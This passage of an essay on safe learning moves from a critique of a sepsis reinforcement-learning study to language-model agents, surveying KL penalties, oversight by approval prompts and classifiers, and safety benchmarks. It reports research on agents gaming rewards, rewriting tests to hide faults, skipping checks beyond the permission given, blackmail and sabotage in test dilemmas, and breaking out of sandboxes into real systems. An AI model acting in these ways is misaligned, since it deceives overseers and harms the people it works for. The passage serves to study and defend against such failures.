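This matches the E-value that Murray and colleagues cite. A hidden factor that made patients 46 per cent more likely to be treated as the rule recommends, and 46 per cent more likely to survive, could account for the entire benefit. Prompt, effective antibiotics could plausibly have an effect that strong. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for this risk in several ways. In one test, they replaced death with an outcome the rule should not affect: whether a death fell in an odd or an even block of time.

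Severity scores don't reliably show which patients are alike either. OVISS uses a common score, SOFA, to describe patients at the start and in its reward. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that part of this score depends on the dose of drugs like norepinephrine. Two equally ill patients can therefore get different scores if their doctors treat them differently.

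The doctors did treat them differently. Clinicians at the Californian hospitals typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, while those at a group of hospitals in Pennsylvania waited until 0.6. This conflicts with the assumption that a teacher acts alike in similar states, but it provides examples of both choices, which the cooling records lacked. However, hospitals differ in many other ways, and within one hospital the sicker patients tend to get more drugs, much as the hotter rooms got more cold water. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a simulator learned from such records can amplify their bias.

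### Was the baseline fair?

Murray and colleagues also object to the simple rules that OVISS compared its program with. One rule started vasopressin only once the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, which is later than current guidelines and evidence suggest. They propose 0.25 as a more realistic threshold. A learned rule may beat such an outdated rule by doing little more than starting vasopressin earlier.

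The reward is also open to dispute. A death subtracts 20 points, while a reduction in norepinephrine adds 1. Before discounting, 20 reductions would offset one death, and a patient's record can last 120 hours. Murray and colleagues suggest a test in which these smaller rewards can never outweigh a death. They also praise the study's use of several outside data sets and its clear reporting.

Randomised trials are less encouraging. In a pooled analysis that Murray and colleagues cite, vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by 5 per cent, but the margin of error includes no effect. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for clinicians, also notes that earlier trials found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials make a large benefit less likely, though they don't refute OVISS, which concerns the timing of the drug for each patient.

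Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* argues that the severity of shock matters more than any cut-off in hours.

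Other sepsis programs face a similar difficulty because nobody can test them freely on patients. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) therefore includes agreement with clinicians among its measures. This measure rewards a program for copying clinicians even where they were wrong. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes artificially changing a patient's measurements and checking whether the recommended treatment responds as guidelines require. Luo and colleagues did much the same for chillers. They changed a temperature setting by half a degree and checked that the predicted energy use changed in the right direction.

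A randomised trial could settle part of the dispute. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes one in which hospitals start vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4. Both strategies are within normal practice, and doctors can depart from them for individual patients. The trial can show whether starting earlier helps on average, but it doesn't test the learned rule. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings.

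### Machines and tasks without a teacher

Engineers can measure a new aircraft's speed, height and angle precisely, but no pilot has flown it before. Test pilots draw on experience with other aircraft and extend the range of speeds in small steps. This works when warning signs appear before the danger does. Flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart, may become violent within a small increase in speed, so a safe speed can be only a few knots below a fatal one.

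Mannucci and colleagues describe *lead-to-fatal* states, from which every future ends in disaster. A sensor that detects nearby walls doesn't detect these states. An experienced teacher would know to turn back before reaching one, but an agent in a new machine has to use a model to work out when to turn back.

New cooling technology lacks a safe teacher only until engineers have commissioned the first system. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test environment for liquid-cooled supercomputers, rules out free experimentation on a live machine worth millions of dollars. It proposes training a program in simulation, testing it with real hardware, running it in shadow mode and then giving it control of a small, non-critical part of the plant. Shadow mode requires a working controller, which can serve as the teacher.

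Open-ended tasks in unfamiliar settings often lack both a safe teacher and a usable distance. Suppose a robot has to clear out a house it has never seen. Nobody has demonstrated the job in that house, and a person watching the robot might not know what the objects are worth. Two sheets of paper in a drawer may look almost the same even if one is an old receipt and the other is a will. Measuring a sheet's size, colour or position doesn't show whether the robot can safely throw it away, because that depends on what the sheet means to the owner.

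### How the fields compare

| Field | Teacher | Can it act in time? | Distance | Does danger change smoothly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling data centres and buildings | Existing controller | Usually, since temperatures change slowly | Temperatures, flows and loads | Mostly, except when the plant changes mode |
| Tuning a flying robot | Settings that already work | Yes, with enough height | Difference between settings | Mostly, until stability fails |
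| Particle accelerators | Operators' earlier settings | Yes, with an automatic cut-off | Difference between magnet currents | Often, up to the point where the beam hits the pipe |
| Nerve stimulation | Clinician who sets the limits | Usually | Difference in current | Yes for current, doubtful between electrodes |
| Road driving | Safety driver | Not always | Positions and speeds | Often not, because intentions and ice are hard to measure |
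| Online services | Production policy | Yes for minor harms | Users' past behaviour | Doubtful |
| Septic shock | Clinicians | Yes, but the harm may appear late | Measurements and severity scores | Disputed |
| New vehicles and machines | None at first | No | Physical measurements | Often unknown |
| Open-ended tasks in unfamiliar settings | Usually none | No | None that tracks danger | No |

A field's place in the table can change with the task. Deciding whether a patient should receive vasopressin requires a judgement about similar patients, and the outcome may not be known for weeks. A pump that adjusts norepinephrine to hold a blood pressure chosen by the doctor gets feedback within minutes and measures the danger directly. That task is much closer to cooling a server room, even though the patient is the same.

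Whether driving has a safe teacher and a usable distance also depends on the setting. On a closed track with wide verges, a program learning to stay in its lane can use its distance from the edge, and a driver has time to correct it. On a crowded street, that distance is not enough, because the program also needs to predict what the people around the car will do.

Cooling can go from having a safe teacher to lacking one. BCOOLER chose settings for a plant that engineers had already made safe, and it handed control back to the plant's existing controller when no safe action was left. If the same program had to start up an untested plant, it would have no such controller to hand back to.

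## Do language-model agents meet either condition?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks with tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. People give these agents many of the open-ended jobs that seem to lack both a safe teacher and a usable distance. The agents do have something like a teacher, since they learn from human writing and demonstrations, and something like a distance, since their training often penalizes them for moving too far from a reference model.

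### A penalty on changes in behaviour

Developers usually train such a model in stages. It first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing. Then it learns from demonstrations of good answers and tasks done well. Finally, it practises tasks, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The score is rarely a perfect measure of what the developers want, so the agent may find bad ways to raise it. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty when the agent's behaviour departs from that of a reference model, typically a copy from before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

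expected reward − λ × KL(*p*‖*q*)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σₐ *p*(*a*) × log(*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*))

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, and *q*(*a*) is the probability that the reference model does. The logarithms are natural, so the divergence is measured in *nats*. Suppose the reference model deletes a file 1 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves it alone, while the agent deletes it half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats. If the reference model never deletes the file, any chance of the agent deleting it makes the divergence infinite, so the agent can't delete it either.

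The penalty is much weaker against actions that the reference model rarely takes. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the best policy under this objective multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by e^(reward/λ), then rescales them to sum to 1. With λ at 1, if the reference model takes an action once in a thousand times and that action earns 7 points more than the alternative, its probability under the best policy is about 52 per cent.

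KL divergence isn't a distance in the mathematical sense, because it isn't symmetric. In the file example, it falls from 1.6 nats to 0.6 if the agent and the reference model swap places. More importantly, it compares two ways of behaving in the same state, so it doesn't measure whether that state resembles anything in the training data. An agent in a completely unfamiliar situation incurs no penalty if it does what the reference model would do there, even if that behavior is only a guess.

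### Why an imitator is not the person it imitates

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a reference model that has learned to imitate careful people is not a safe teacher in new situations.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never wipes a disk, but a model that imitates this person does so 0.5 per cent of the time because it can't rule the action out. The person's divergence from the model is only 0.005 nats, and an agent that copies the model exactly has a divergence of 0 nats from it. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes wipes a disk and the person never does.

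The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. Suppose it has records of a clerk making thousands of honest payments. The records fit two explanations equally well: "this clerk always pays honestly" and "this clerk pays honestly until the first payment in a new currency, then does whatever maximises the reward". If the second explanation takes 20 more bits to write down, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. More records don't lower that relative weight until one includes a payment in the new currency.

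A reward-seeking agent can wait for that payment and then follow the second explanation. The switch adds at most 20 bits of divergence, or about 14 nats, however long the agent keeps acting that way. In general, the extra bits have to describe the new event, the reward, a short search program, and a number that depends on the reward the agent aims for and on the imitator's earlier predictions. None of these depends directly on how much the person has demonstrated. As the records grow, the events that remain new need longer descriptions, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length needed for the simplest one grows extremely slowly.

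The theorem shows that a bad policy with a small penalty exists, but not that training will find it. Also, no real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary training would produce a policy that exploits the same weakness.

### A teacher who learned to say nothing

In the experiment, Mixtral, an openly available language model, served as both the reference model and the student in a simulated conversation. The agent played the teacher. A second program rated how positive each student reply sounded, and that rating was the agent's reward. Instead of a penalty, the agent had a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

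With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Silent turns were short, so the agent could collect many of these rewards before the conversation reached its length limit. Most of the divergence from the reference model came at the start, because after a few turns of silence on both sides, the reference model also assigned high probability to silence. With 10 nats, the agent managed to stay silent only some of the time.

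Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time. In longer conversations, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per word was lower. A developer who monitors only the average divergence per word could miss such a change in behaviour.

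A silent teacher is annoying but not catastrophic, and the experiment doesn't confirm every step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. But Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent can stay close to an imitator while doing something that the imitated people would hardly ever do. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always produce a behaviour that the imitator produces once in 22,000 conversations.

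They propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 to the person archiving a file, and the remaining probability to deleting it. The imitator archives with probability 0.8, deletes with probability 0, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If one of the plausible models is correct, an agent within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the real person.

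This approach again needs a teacher who answers questions during learning, although the requests become rare over time. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a real language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group may not include the explanation that matters.

### Can people still demonstrate the task?

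Even an agent that imitates perfectly needs a teacher who can demonstrate the task, and in theoretical physics agents can now do calculations that few people could demonstrate. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less, but the researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

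The researchers first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong. They then consulted the experts again and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was right. An agent trained on the original solutions would have learned those errors, and one rewarded for matching them would have lost reward when it answered correctly.

People are still needed for other parts of the work. Chandra and colleagues report that agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable one when they get stuck. The evidence for this is experience and conversations, not measurements.

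A wrong physics answer in a test harms nobody, so these results don't show that people can no longer teach agents to act safely. A safe teacher can be much worse at the task than the agent, as the clumsy helicopter controller was. Someone who can't do a calculation can still show an agent not to email the result to a stranger. But when safety depends on the answer itself, as when calculating how much load a bridge can carry, a person who can't do the calculation can't demonstrate the safe choice.

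### Checking and vetoing

Checking an action usually takes less skill than demonstrating it, as with Kosoy's advisor. The physicists could recognise their errors once they had seen from Astra's answers where to look. Vetoing an action can take even less skill, as it did for the person overseeing the Atari games. Developers of coding agents have relied heavily on this by having their agents ask the user before running a command or changing a file.

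The weak point is the user's attention. Users approve 97 per cent of requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that the testers stopped 143 out of 1,053, about 14 per cent. They stopped roughly 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate didn't decline. Anthropic now uses automated review by default for many of its customers.

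The classifier is a better overseer than a tired person, but it still missed about one dangerous command in nine, so it isn't a safe teacher in the sense the earlier methods require.

### Similar text, different danger

An agent's state is largely text: the user's request, earlier messages, and whatever the tools return. A program can compare the meanings of two texts by using a neural network to turn each one into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Texts on similar subjects usually get similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings can serve as the distance between the texts. This avoids some of the problems with counting changed letters, but two requests on the same subject can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

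*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 48 pairs of scenarios written to isolate such differences. In one pair, the user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent is about to move a thumbnail image to the trash in one scenario, where it can be restored for 30 days, and to delete the same image permanently in the other. Other pairs change how much is at stake, who will see the result, or whether the user asked for the action. Pochampally didn't measure embedding distances, but any distance based mainly on subject matter would put the two scenarios in such a pair close together. A detector for unusual text might flag neither of them.

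The benchmark also shows how a crude measure can look better than it is. A rule that searches for risky words matched the human judges' decisions on 69 per cent of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten language models tested. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19 per cent), while the models' decisions shifted in the intended direction in 46 to 71 per cent of pairs. These figures are rough, because the judges were three students who often disagreed, and the scenarios in some pairs differed in more than one way.

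Harder tests give similar results. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, such as a name in the request or an entry in a database. The agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and random choice gets at most a quarter. The best of 17 models got 59.5 per cent. The study predates the newest models, which may do better. *AURA-Eval* (2026) uses pairs that share a subject and a goal but differ in whether the user's request can be carried out safely.

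Agents do much better when told which differences matter. Pochampally gave three models written rules about when to ask, and the models followed the rules with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy. Like the remedy for the X-ray example, this works only for boundaries that somebody has thought of.

### Permission carried too far

Agents that keep notes between sessions have to decide where old advice still applies. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. A user first asked the agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and told it not to keep asking for confirmation. The agent wrote itself a note. In a later session, it faced a simulated high-stakes task where a check would have revealed a problem.

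Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1 per cent of the time. With a note, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent of episodes and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the kind of task. The chores all involved code, but the notes did about as much harm in everyday tasks such as payments. A language model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of ten and those of the later tasks at a median of 9.

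In the terms used for the mentor's advice, the agent applied an answer far outside the region where it was known to be safe. One cause was that 93 per cent of the 599 notes recorded broader permission than the user had given. A note that reads "don't ask when deleting old to-do files" does no harm elsewhere if the agent follows it exactly, but one that reads only "don't ask" leads the agent to skip the check everywhere.

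Better notes wouldn't solve the whole problem. When the researchers gave these two models the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, the agents still skipped the check in 10 to 60 per cent of episodes. The transcript included information about the original context, but the agents generalised beyond it.

The same thing happened with software tests. Agents spent several sessions correctly updating outdated tests. They then encountered correct tests and faulty code, and some rewrote the tests to hide the fault. On a separate benchmark where passing the tests requires cheating, notes from such sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent but barely affected Claude Fable 5's.

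### Training on cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on examples that closely resemble a failure was not the best way to prevent it, which suggests that similar texts do not necessarily call for similar behaviour. They studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests.

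The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas, and the rate fell only to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set of such examples. But direct training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

A very different set of examples, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma but doesn't have to act itself, worked better. This set matched the best result on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on an automated audit. Similarity between the training examples and the test was therefore a poor guide to how well the training generalized.

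Small changes in the setting could also affect behaviour a great deal. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 had been ordinary conversation without tools, and it didn't carry over well to agents. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations reduced misbehaviour substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the task. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training was missing, the model fell back on patterns from human writing, including stories about badly behaved AIs. One would expect an imitator to fail this way in a new situation, though these experiments didn't test the KL penalty.

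### Practising in a sandbox

Since agents lack a reliable teacher and a reliable distance between states, developers usually let them make mistakes in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer where the agent can run programs and change files without affecting anything outside. If the agent deletes everything, the developer starts a fresh copy, just as the helicopter simulator is reset after a crash.

This works only if the isolation holds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during security tests, models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that reached real organisations' systems from a test environment and mostly took those systems for part of the exercise.

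The second case is also a failure of similarity. An agent that has practised on realistic imitations may see little difference between an imitation and the real thing. Behaviour that was harmless in the exercise then does real damage.

Better isolation would fix the leaks, but an agent would still need some protection outside the laboratory. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* argues that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations in the real world that its laboratory training didn't include.

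### Before an irreversible action

A chatbot's mistakes are usually wrong statements that the user can ignore, but an agent may mistakenly make a change that outlasts the conversation. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step can also limit later corrections.

Agents often notice the problem too late. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancel a flight, find they can't book a suitable replacement, and only then tell the user. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), one model had to cancel a record when another record also matched the request. Under one set of conditions, in 63 per cent of the runs where it went ahead, the model mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

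A developer also cannot rely on a model's answers about what it would do. Every model that Pochampally tested asked for permission less often when it had to carry out a task than when it judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate was 47.5 per cent when judging and 4.2 per cent when acting.

A program outside the model can instead hold certain actions until somebody confirms them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes by how easily a person could reverse their effects, and applied a guard based on these classes to recorded runs. In all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible, the guard would have stopped that action. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data would have stopped it in 18 of those runs. The guard added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless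 runs.

This approach needs no distance between states, because somebody has classified the actions in advance. But the classification is uncertain, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that a reviewer approved with help from an AI matched the original list. Whether a change can be undone also depends on what the program saved beforehand and what has happened since. 29 successes are too few to show how often the guard would fail.

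A confirmation step can rely on evidence as well as the user's approval. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. A gate blocked deletions and reversals until the agent cited evidence from its files or the user confirmed a second time. The agents still often admitted to mistakes they hadn't made, but needless corrections fell by about 72 per cent. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent look for reasons an action would be wrong before carrying it out, because a search for supporting evidence may miss a decisive fact.

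When a gate leaves the decision to a person, its value depends on how carefully that person reads the request. Nine extra requests in 1,209 runs should cause little fatigue, but Anthropic's testers let through more than four out of five dangerous commands even early in a session.
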